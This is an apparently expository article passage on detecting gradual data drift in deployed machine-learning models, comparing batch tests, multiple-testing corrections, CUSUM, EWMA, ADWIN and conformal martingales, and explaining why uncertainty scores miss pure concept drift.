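A larger batch makes a test more sensitive but takes longer to collect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one set of aerial photographs and applied them to others. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then tested the networks' internal representations in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images.

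Detection generally improved with window size, but the tests differed widely. One library's Cramér-von Mises test detected most shifted windows of only 16 images, while another library's test, based on a different distance, needed far larger windows. These rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't show how often each test would raise a false alarm on ordinary images. On the same shift, scoring individual images by their highest class probability ranked a shifted image above a familiar one only 72% of the time.

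Almansour and Tonguz measured how long each test took to run but not how long each window took to fill, which depends on how quickly images arrive. For the example classifier, collecting inputs accounts for almost all the delay. At 100 inputs a week, a window of 16 takes about a day to fill, and a batch of 400 takes four weeks.

Waiting for a larger batch can be worthwhile when drift is gradual. The true Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance reaches the 5% threshold in about week 35 with weekly batches of 100, but in about week 20 with four-week batches of 400, which lower the threshold to 0.073. A weekly test could detect a large, sudden change within days, while a four-week test might not run for almost a month. An operator can run both, as long as the thresholds allow for the extra tests.

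### Repeated tests

A 5% false alarm rate is low for one test but high for a monitor that runs every week. In a year without drift, 52 independent tests produce 2.6 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 93%.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the 52 weekly tests, so each test must use a significance level of about 0.001. This raises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from 0.139 to about 0.20 and cuts the chance of detecting the running drift in week 30 from about two thirds to less than a quarter. The limit of three standard errors above the reference mean is similarly strict, with about a 7% chance of a false alarm in a year.

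Singh's paper says that Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables show identical false alarm counts with and without the correction. The paper also gives the corrected significance level for 14 features as about 0.007, when 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov results are puzzling too. One test a day at the 5% level should produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and testing 14 features separately should produce more, but Singh recorded an average of at most 0.4 days with an alarm. Tied values can make the test raise alarms less than 5% of the time, which may explain part of the shortfall. The low counts are therefore weak evidence that the test rarely raises false alarms in general.

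Testing many groups at once creates the same problem within a single week. If an operator tests 20 hospitals at the 5% level, one false alarm a week is normal. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0025 for each hospital. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.)

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of 0.05 × k/20. It then flags every hospital up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so Benjamini-Hochberg flags four hospitals, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

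This procedure needs all the p-values at once, and its standard guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between tests. Dolin and colleagues point to two newer methods for deployments with many monitors. SAFFRON handles tests that arrive one after another, and e-BH replaces p-values with another measure of evidence that remains valid however the tests depend on each other.

These corrections limit false alarms, but combining weak evidence from successive weeks requires other methods, which carry evidence from one batch to the next.

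### The case for formal testing in digital health

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical monitoring should use formal hypothesis tests with stated error rates instead of occasional manual checks. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software already emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. With a formal test, a hospital commits to a threshold in advance, and others can reproduce the result.

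Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after deployment, and clinicians choose τ based on how large a drop would matter to patients. For example, if τ is two percentage points, a fall in accuracy from 91% to 90% would not justify an alarm, even if a lot of data confirmed it. The first stage has no tolerance, so in a large hospital it could constantly flag trivial changes. Adding a tolerance like the one Potgieter and colleagues use would help.

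The second stage usually needs correct answers for live cases, which hospitals often lack. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests lose power when the data have many dimensions. Reducing each patient's data to one uncertainty score avoids this problem, but the test then misses any change that doesn't affect the score.

A test's stated error rate is also reliable only if the test's assumptions hold. Dolin and colleagues assume that data within each period are independent, but hospitals often scan the same patient repeatedly. In the earlier example, where ten patients each supplied ten of the week's 100 inputs, a test of the mean with a nominal 5% error rate would raise a false alarm in about 40% of weeks. Averaging each patient's scores and calculating the standard error from the ten averages would largely correct this.

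## Adding up small changes over time

A batch test checks each week separately. Ten weeks in a row slightly above the baseline may trigger no alarm, even though the chance of such a run without drift is only about 1 in 1,000. Sequential methods accumulate evidence from week to week. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that checking each observation separately against a limit loses information, and that using past observations helps most when the change is small.

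### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each week's mean lies above the baseline. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a plain running total would not work because chance deviations carry it further and further from zero. After a year without drift, the total's standard deviation is more than seven times that of a single week.

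Page's method makes two changes to the plain total. It subtracts a small allowance k every week, so the sum tends to fall when nothing has changed, and it resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the week's deviation from the baseline in standard errors, and the monitor signals drift when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The example classifier has a baseline of 0.40 and a weekly standard error of 0.01. With an allowance of 0.5, a weekly mean of 0.412 adds 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.7, to the sum. A mean of 0.403 subtracts 0.2.

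The running drift adds 0.1 standard errors a week. With a threshold of 5, and ignoring noise, the sum grows as follows:

| Weeks since the drift began | Mean score | Deviation | Added this week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.406 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.412 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.414 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
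| 15 | 0.415 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in week 15, compared with week 30 for a limit of three standard errors on single weeks.

The allowance determines what size of change the CUSUM detects fastest. For normally distributed data and a jump of δ standard errors, the best allowance is δ/2, so 0.5 suits a jump of one standard error. Bourazas cites a proof that no other method with the same false alarm rate detects that jump sooner. The proof doesn't cover a ramp, because a ramp has no single size.

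The standard figures for CUSUM also assume that weekly means are independent, that their spread stays constant, and that the baseline is known. (A baseline only 0.005 too low would produce a false alarm about every 38 weeks.)

### False alarms and delays

According to tables from the software company SAS, a CUSUM with these settings raises a false alarm once in 931 weeks on average, compared with once in about 741 for the limit on single weeks. An operator who also wants to detect falls in uncertainty can run a second CUSUM in the other direction. The two together raise a false alarm once in 465 weeks on average, compared with once in 370 for a limit on single weeks in both directions, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. The CUSUM therefore raises fewer false alarms, as well as detecting the drift sooner.

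However, ignoring noise exaggerates the CUSUM's speed advantage, which is four or five weeks on average rather than 15. With noise, some weekly means cross the three-standard-error limit by chance well before week 30, so that rule first raises an alarm after 18 or 19 weeks on average, compared with about 14 for the CUSUM.

The advantage grows as the drift gets slower. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's documentation for a statistics package, reproduces published average run lengths for CUSUMs on a ramp. The thresholds in the next table are 9.66, 5.62 and 3.904 for the three allowances, so each CUSUM gives about one false alarm in 1,730 weeks. The last column is for the three-standard-error limit, which gives more than twice as many false alarms.

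| Rise per week, in standard errors | Allowance 0.25 | Allowance 0.5 | Allowance 0.75 | Limit on single weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.9 weeks | 61.8 weeks | 69.3 weeks | About 92 weeks |
| 0.1 (the running drift) | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | About 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | About 5.5 |

The choice of allowance hardly matters for the running drift. For a drift ten times slower, an allowance of 0.25 leads to detection 12 weeks sooner than an allowance of 0.75.

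The better rule after a jump depends on the jump's size. The CUSUM figures below come from SAS and use an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5.

| Jump, in standard errors | CUSUM, average weeks to alarm | Limit on single weeks, average weeks to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Bourazas notes that engineers often combine both rules to detect small and large changes. For the example classifier, the two rules together would raise a false alarm at most about once every 410 weeks.

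A CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, because the drift probably began just after the sum was last at zero. When the drift is gradual, this estimate tends to be late. In the running example, the sum stays at zero for the first five weeks, so the estimated start is week 6. Noise can shift the estimate in either direction. In Bourazas's example, the mean changed at the 11th sample and the alarm came at the 13th, but the sum was last at zero at the seventh, so the estimated start was the eighth sample, three too early.

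### When the assumptions fail

Correlation between neighbouring weeks can make false alarms much more frequent. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm once every 200 observations on average. If each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, it raises one every 38 observations on average. A deployed model's weekly values could be correlated if the same patients returned week after week.

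The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the previous one and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. But this also removes some of the drift. If consecutive observations have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio of a slow drift to the noise is only about 58% as large in the prediction errors as in the original scores.

A change in spread can also trigger the alarm. In the same design, doubling the standard deviation reduces the average time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15, even if the mean stays the same. An operator who sees an alarm should therefore check whether the weekly means have risen or have only become more variable.

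The CUSUM also works for counts. The operator in the running example has an alarm that normally flags one input a week. To detect a rise to two flags a week, the operator can each week add the number of flags to a running sum and subtract an allowance of (2 − 1)/(ln 2 − ln 1), or about 1.44. This sum needs its own threshold.

### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, combines each week's deviation with the average so far:

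Aₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Aₜ₋₁

With λ = 0.1, the current week gets a weight of 10%, the week before gets 9%, and each earlier week gets a tenth less than the week after it. Without drift, the standard deviation of the weighted average is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.23 weekly standard errors. An alarm limit of 2.8 times that, or 0.64, produces about one false alarm in 1,000 weeks if the operator looks only for rises.

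When the true mean changes at a constant rate, the EWMA eventually lags about nine weeks behind it. It can still raise an early alarm because its limit is much lower than the limit for a single week. Ignoring noise, it detects the running drift in week 14 and a jump of one standard error in the tenth week of the jump. The CUSUM takes 15 and 11 weeks, so the two are almost equally fast.

The EWMA makes the same assumptions as the CUSUM, and its λ works like the CUSUM's allowance. A small λ averages over more weeks, which suits slow drift, while a large λ responds faster to big jumps. R Documentation's *xDewma.arl* lists three designs that each raise one false alarm in 500 observations. When the mean rises by 0.001 standard errors per observation, they take 289, 231 and 185 observations to detect the drift. In Knoth's tables, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8 takes 187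 observations, about as long as the fastest of these designs, but raises only one false alarm in about 737.

An EWMA does not reset to zero, so after several weeks of unusually low uncertainty it starts below the baseline and takes longer to reach the limit. Srivastava and Wu, in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found the EWMA less efficient than the CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts procedures at detecting jumps when false alarms have to be rare. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* reports that earlier literature recommends both the EWMA and the CUSUM for drift. An operator can reasonably choose the EWMA because it estimates the recent mean directly, which makes it easier to read.

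### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test is a version of the CUSUM for operators who have no baseline. It compares each week with the mean of all weeks so far, z̄ᵢ:

Uₜ = Σ (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ − k)

The test signals drift when Uₜ is more than h above its lowest earlier value. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as resetting a CUSUM to zero, so the running mean is the only real difference between the two methods.

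During a slow, steady rise, the running mean rises with the data and hides part of the drift. If the monitor and the drift start at the same time, the gap between the current week and the running mean grows only half as fast as the drift. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, the alarm comes in week 25 instead of week 15. If the monitor has already run for a year without drift, the alarm comes in week 16 of the drift, because the stable weeks keep the running mean low.

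The test assumes that the early data are normal. After a stable year, it detects a jump of one standard error in 13 weeks, but it can't detect a jump that happened before monitoring began. An operator with a good reference set should use a CUSUM with a fixed baseline.

### Adaptive windowing

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, adjusts how much past data it compares. As Winter and colleagues describe it, ADWIN adds each new score to a window and looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with different means. If it finds one, it signals drift and discards the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

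The two means have to differ by more than

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores in the window, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. The operator chooses a sensitivity δ. Common software divides δ by the logarithm of the window size to get δ′, to allow for the many possible dividing points.

ADWIN's guarantees hold for any distribution of scores, bell-shaped or not, as long as the scores are independent and fall within a known range, usually 0 to 1. Its threshold has to be high to cover all these distributions. Suppose ADWIN's window starts with the example classifier's 2,500 reference scores and δ is 0.002, a common default. Ignoring noise, ADWIN would need about 660 inputs, or nearly seven weeks, to detect a jump of 0.03 in the mean score. A CUSUM takes 2.6 weeks on average to detect the same jump.

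ADWIN would detect the drift in about week 28. The best split at that point separates the latest 16 weeks from all earlier weeks. The means of the two parts differ by about 0.018, or six standard errors, which is strong evidence of drift. A less cautious rule would have detected it much sooner.

ADWIN keeps older data in its window until an alarm, so it can accumulate evidence of a slow drift, which a comparison with a reference from four weeks ago cannot do. After the alarm, however, the higher recent scores become the new baseline. A long drift then appears as a series of separate small changes, so the operator still needs a fixed reference to measure the total.

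*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* uses a similar search. The method tries every dividing point, takes the smallest p-value, and discards older data after an alarm. But its significance level applies to each comparison, not to the whole search, so the overall false alarm rate can be higher than the stated level.

### Applying ADWIN to uncertainty scores

Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, combined ADWIN with Monte Carlo dropout. Their algorithm works as follows:

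1. For each input, run the network 50 times for classification or 100 times for regression, and average the predictions.
2. Compute the uncertainty score, which is the entropy of the average for classification and the variance of the predictions for regression.
3. Pass the score to ADWIN.
4. If ADWIN signals drift, obtain correct answers for the most recent inputs, equal to 1% of the whole stream, and retrain the network on these and the original training data.

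The researchers trained each network on the first 5% of a stream and used the next 10% to tune ADWIN. They adjusted its sensitivity until it detected one drift in this validation data. If it found none at the default of 0.002, they kept the default. This tuning suits a stream with a clear break. On a slow ramp, where the data change constantly, there's no natural reason to count one drift rather than three, so the tuning partly determines how often the network will be retrained.

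The first tests of the algorithm used two artificial streams with known drifts. Some drifts changed the right answers, while others changed only the inputs. The comparison method, KSWIN, applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each input feature separately.

| Stream | Method | Average detection delay, in inputs | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Uncertainty | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
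| Friedman | Input features | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | Uncertainty | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Input features | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

Monitoring uncertainty produced no false alarms but took two to five times as long to detect the drifts. Baier and colleagues counted alarms about harmless input changes as false, which favours their method. But this explains only a little of the difference in false alarms, because the Friedman stream had two harmless changes and KSWIN raised 17 false alarms. A more likely cause is testing many features without correcting enough for the number of tests.

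The researchers then used ten real data streams. They didn't know when drift occurred in most of these, so they measured how well the network predicted after retraining. One stream especially relevant to gradual drift contains optical sensor readings of flying insects, which a network sorts into six types while the temperature slowly rises. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

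| When the network was retrained | Correlation score | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.052 | 0 |
| At random times | 0.210 | 4 |
| At evenly spaced times | 0.211 | 4 |
| After alarms from input features | 0.191 | 4 |
| After alarms from uncertainty | 0.242 | 4 |
| After alarms from prediction errors | 0.251 | 3 |

A detector based on uncertainty did almost as well as one that needed the correct answer for every input. But most of the improvement came from retraining itself, since retraining at even intervals achieved more than four fifths of the gain without any drift detection. All the scores were still low.

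Among the methods with limited labels, retraining after uncertainty alarms did best on seven of the eight classification streams and tied on the eighth. It also did best on both regression streams. On one of these, where the task was to predict air pollution, the error was 1.170 without retraining, 1.231 with evenly spaced retraining, and 1.151 with retraining after uncertainty alarms. So the timing of retraining can matter even when the number of retrainings is the same.

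### Does the timing of retraining matter for slow drift?

Winter and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2023 with five ways of estimating uncertainty on seven classification streams. They tested a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks, and two less common methods, SWAG and ASH. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights a network passes through during training, then averages the predictions of networks sampled from it. ASH sets many of the activations in a late layer to zero before the network predicts.

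The five methods had similar results overall. On a stream of electricity prices, for example, the correlation scores ranged only from 0.405 to 0.438. The differences were larger on the slow insect streams. SWAG scored 0.301 on the steadily warming stream, while the others scored between 0.231 and 0.241.

The researchers also compared retraining after SWAG alarms with retraining the same number of times at even intervals. The next table shows their results for the insect streams alongside those of Baier and colleagues, who used Monte Carlo dropout.

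| Temperature change | Baier: after alarms | Baier: evenly spaced | Winter: after alarms | Winter: evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.516 | 0.475 | 0.514 | 0.459 |
| Slow | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Slow cycles with sudden changes | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.445 | 0.483 |
| Repeated slow cycles | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.302 | 0.344 |

In both studies, alarms have the advantage when the change is sudden. In Winter and colleagues' results, that advantage disappears on the slow stream and reverses on the two streams with cycles.

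The choice of SWAG may explain one of these reversals. On the stream with both slow and sudden changes, SWAG was the weakest of the five methods, and the other four scored between 0.518 and 0.531 with their own alarms. On the repeated slow cycles, however, SWAG was the best of the five, and evenly spaced retraining still beat it. Random variation is also unlikely to explain that result, because the gap of 0.042, averaged over five runs, is almost four times the standard deviation between runs.

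A more general reason is that steady drift has no best moment for retraining. Suppose the extra error grows in proportion to a model's age, so that its total grows with the square of the time the model serves. Over 40 weeks, four models that each serve ten weeks accumulate 4 × 10², or 400, units of extra error. If alarms arrive in clusters, so that three models serve five weeks each and the fourth serves 25, the total is 3 × 5² + 25², or 700. Under sudden drift, retraining is valuable just after the change but almost useless just before it.

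Winter and colleagues also retrained more often on the repeated slow cycles, 21 times compared with ten for Baier and colleagues. Frequent retraining at even intervals leaves little time for any model to become outdated, so a detector helps less. The studies set ADWIN's sensitivity differently too. Winter and colleagues used values from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰, depending on the stream, which suggests that no single setting works for every stream.

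Detection is still useful for slow drift despite these results. In both studies, the evenly spaced schedule used the same number of retrainings as the detector, and an operator without a detector wouldn't know whether to retrain twice a year or twenty times. A sensible policy is to retrain on a regular schedule and use the CUSUM to check whether that schedule is frequent enough. Neither study measured how long detection took on a slowly drifting stream, so their scores are weak evidence about delay.

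More recent work without labels also often considers sudden change first. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) split the training, reference and live data into batches and tested whether the live batches were further from the training batches than the reference batches were. They limit the method to abrupt drift, and it tests one whole window at a time, so it doesn't add up evidence across windows.

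### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence over time without assuming a particular distribution of scores. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. This holds for independent inputs from an unchanging distribution. A gradual rise in scores violates it because the higher scores tend to come later.

For each new input, the software computes a conformal p-value, much as Transcend does for malware. It adds the input's uncertainty score to the comparison set, then finds the share of scores in that set that are at least as high as the new one, breaking ties at random. Without drift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When uncertainty rises, low p-values become more common.

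The next step is easiest to understand as gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that p-values will be low. After each input, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Without drift the average factor is exactly 1, so no strategy can make money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence of drift. The monitor signals when the money reaches c times its starting value. Without drift, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality.

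With c = 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the model runs. A CUSUM has no such guarantee, and with one false alarm every 931 weeks on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 43%.

The drawback is a longer delay in detecting a slow ramp. Betting with ε = −1 loses money on typical data, even though the average factor is 1, because a few very lucky sequences account for much of the average. In the running example, this bet starts to gain money only in about week 16, and even a gambler who began then would need until about week 21 to reach 100, ignoring noise. These figures assume a fixed comparison set of 2,500 scores. The exact guarantee requires adding each new input's score to the set, which delays the alarm to about week 27 because the drifted scores gradually make later ones look less unusual.

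After a jump of 0.03, the same bet against a fixed set would reach 100 in just over 100 inputs, or about a week. Smaller bets start to gain earlier on a ramp but grow more slowly. Practical strategies divide the money among several bets, including no bet, and move it between them as p-values arrive.

### Weighted martingales

An ordinary martingale responds to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a weighted version that adapts to mild covariate shift. For example, if young patients have become twice as common, the software doubles the weight of young patients in the comparison set relative to the others. A new patient then looks unusual only if they stand out from a mix of patients similar to the current one.

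The method runs two martingales side by side. The main one measures how far each prediction lies from the correct answer, so it needs labels. The other uses only the inputs and measures their distance to their nearest neighbours in earlier data. When the input martingale detects a change, the software starts to estimate the weights and updates them after each new input. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

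| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too large to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

In a test with medical spending records, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 inputs. Only the ordinary martingale, not the weighted one, raised an unnecessary alarm. They also brightened some CIFAR-10 photographs. The weighted martingale stayed below its alarm level when they brightened just under half the images slightly or 60% of them more strongly. It raised an alarm when they brightened 70% at the highest level.

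For concept drift, the main martingale raised an alarm after 116 to 190 inputs on average across three datasets, less than a third of the delay of a comparable test on labelled losses. Adding the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure reduced this to between 102 and 156. The procedure adds up the fortunes of imaginary gamblers who start betting at every earlier input, so betting losses during a long stable period delay the alarm less. It guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm, but doesn't guarantee that the chance of ever raising one is small.

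The weighted method's theory requires that each new data point depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The researchers added this condition in a later version of the paper after finding that the original theorem was wrong without it. They say the experiments are unaffected.

Slow drift is a particular problem for this method. The main experiments use sudden shifts, but under gradual drift the weights would have to keep adjusting as the inputs change. If they adjust quickly enough, a long covariate shift may never trigger the main alarm. That is appropriate while the model remains accurate on the new inputs, but the comparison set will contain fewer and fewer examples like them, so the estimates will depend on a few heavily weighted old cases. An operator should therefore record how concentrated the weights have become, and keep the input martingale's alarm visible even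 when the main alarm has not triggered.

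## Risks that leave the uncertainty score unchanged

Sequential methods can detect very slow drift, but only if the drift changes the uncertainty scores. Some dangerous changes leave the scores unchanged, and others lower them, which looks like an improvement. Averaging the scores can also hide a change, and someone may deliberately make a change in steps too small to notice.

### When only the right answers change

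Pure concept drift changes the right answers but not the inputs. No monitor that uses only a fixed model's scores can detect it, and the proof is short:

1. A fixed model gives each input x a score s(x), which depends on x but not on the right answer.
2. The chance of a score of at most c is therefore the chance of receiving an input from the set where s(x) ≤ c.
3. Pure concept drift leaves P(X) unchanged, so that chance stays the same. This holds for every c, so the whole distribution of scores stays the same.
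4. The same reasoning applies to sequences of inputs. Any alarm rule based only on scores, including a CUSUM, will raise alarms exactly as often as it would without drift.

Monte Carlo dropout adds randomness to the score, but the proof still holds because this randomness doesn't depend on the right answer. The proof no longer applies if engineers retrain the model on new labels, because retraining changes s.

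Suppose the example classifier has two classes and an error rate of 9%. Each week, the right answer changes for another 0.5% of inputs, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. After 30 weeks, the answers have changed for 15% of inputs, and the error rate has risen to about 21%. The mean score is still 0.40, and the CUSUM raises alarms no more often than before.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a more general limit:

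Best balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + δ)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a monitor detects drift when there is some and how often it raises no alarm when there is none. δ is the largest difference in probability that the old and new input distributions give to the same set of inputs. If δ is 0, no monitor of the scores can beat 50%, which is chance. If δ is 0.1, the best possible is 55%. For a batch or a longer record, δ compares the distributions of whole sequences.

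Sanderink also tested a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks. Averages of the model's predicted errors ranked a bad trading day above a good one only about 55% of the time. A monitor based mainly on how well earlier rankings had turned out did so 72% of the time, but each result was available only after 20 trading days.

### The Lending Club study

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates the limit with 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club issued over 11 years. Solozobov fitted a simple model to the 2008 loans, then tracked its inputs, predictions, entropy and confidence in each later year. In one scenario, Solozobov reversed the record of whether the borrower had defaulted for 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013. The reversals did not change any of the four measures in any of the ten years.

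This confirms the logic, but it isn't an independent finding. The software doesn't read the default records when it computes the measures, so changing those records can't affect the result on any dataset. A nonzero result would have revealed a programming error. Solozobov therefore calls the test a structural verification. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the companion study of about 590,000 card transactions, found the same blind spot for the same reason.

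The natural changes in the loan data are more informative. Between 2013 and 2017, the default rate rose from 16% to 27%, while the model's normalised entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.716. A higher default rate doesn't prove that the model made more errors, but anyone monitoring only entropy would have thought the situation was improving.

### Does the method detect concept drift?

Given the proof, the advice in DataEval's documentation to monitor uncertainty for concept drift is sound only when the inputs change along with the right answers. Tan and colleagues call this mixture drift, and note that without labels a monitor can detect only mixture drift and pure changes in the inputs. For example, a new type of scam usually uses new wording, which may make a spam filter less certain.

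The score responds only to changes in the inputs. Solozobov added identical noise to three loan features in two scenarios, and in one of them also reversed up to 20% of the default records. The uncertainty measures were the same in both, so the size of an alarm doesn't indicate how many correct answers have changed.

DataEval also says that checks on the input features can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and answers when the features appear stable. Many checks examine one feature at a time, so the features can appear stable even when their combinations have changed. Suppose half of all payments are large and half go abroad, in both the training data and the live data. The large payments were domestic in the training data, but now they go abroad. Each feature has the same distribution, but the classifier receives an unfamiliar combination and may become less certain. This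 is covariate shift, because P(X) covers combinations of features as well as single ones.

Comparing two fixed models doesn't remove the blind spot either. Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could reveal concept drift, but if both models are fixed, their disagreement also depends only on the input, so the proof applies to it too. Disagreement becomes useful if one model keeps learning from recent labels.

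Signs of pure concept drift therefore have to come from outside the model, such as a change in the law, a rise in complaints, or staff overturning more of the model's decisions. The direct way to detect it is to check the model's predictions against labels. In *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a detector that used only inputs missed every pure concept change, while one that also used labels found them all.

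### Different inputs with the same scores

The inputs can also change completely without affecting the scores. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its highest class probability as the score. He then replaced each digit in a test stream with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five with the closest scores. The classifier could not label a letter correctly, yet a conformal test martingale behaved just as it did on digits. It did quickly detect a stream of letters that were not matched by score.

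The paper proves that this blind spot exists for any fixed score. When a score reduces a 784-pixel image to one number, many different collections of images produce the same distribution of that number. Natural drift is unlikely to match the old scores this precisely, so the experiment is mainly a warning about deliberate attacks. But natural drift can match them partly, and then the monitor detects only the part that doesn't match.

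Some shifts that leave the scores unchanged are harmless. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs one with two correlated, normally distributed variables, where the score depends on how far the second is from the value predicted from the first. If the correlation is 0.8 and both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the first mean can rise by 10 and the second by 8 without changing the scores. The old prediction rule remains correct after this shift.

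### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Many neural networks can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and computes a weighted sum in each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the gap between two classes' raw outputs usually grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

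Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that these networks are almost always overconfident on such inputs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes this mainly to using a single set of weights, which ignores uncertainty about what the weights should be. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that becomes the most probable far from the training data. An operator using this method should monitor the extra class's probability directly, because a confident prediction of that class has low entropy.

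Decision trees have a similar weakness. A tree gives every value beyond its last threshold the same prediction, with the same confidence.

However, realistic inputs rarely go that far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often move towards a constant, roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that usually means lower confidence. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern, using the highest class probability to separate clean photographs from corrupted ones. Detection performance rose from 56 for the mildest corruption to 75 for the most severe, where 50 would be chance with equal numbers of each. Gradual drift starts at the mild end, where a single input's uncertainty score is barely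 informative.

Confidence can also fall much less than accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use. They added artificial cloud, blur and noise to satellite and aerial images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, and the models were still overconfident. As conditions got worse, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy less and less, and eventually not at all. Temperature scaling didn't help either. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, average calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it.

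The researchers didn't test a monitor of whole batches, so their conclusion that the models' own confidence could not reveal the shift is too strong for that case. If confidence falls from 90% to 60% while accuracy falls from 90% to 20%, the model is badly overconfident, but a batch test would easily detect the drop in confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest using signals from the internal representation instead, such as distance from the training data. But in their results, the encoders whose representations changed least under corruption also tended to be the most overconfident, so a distance score might respond weakly for those models.

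### Drift that lowers uncertainty

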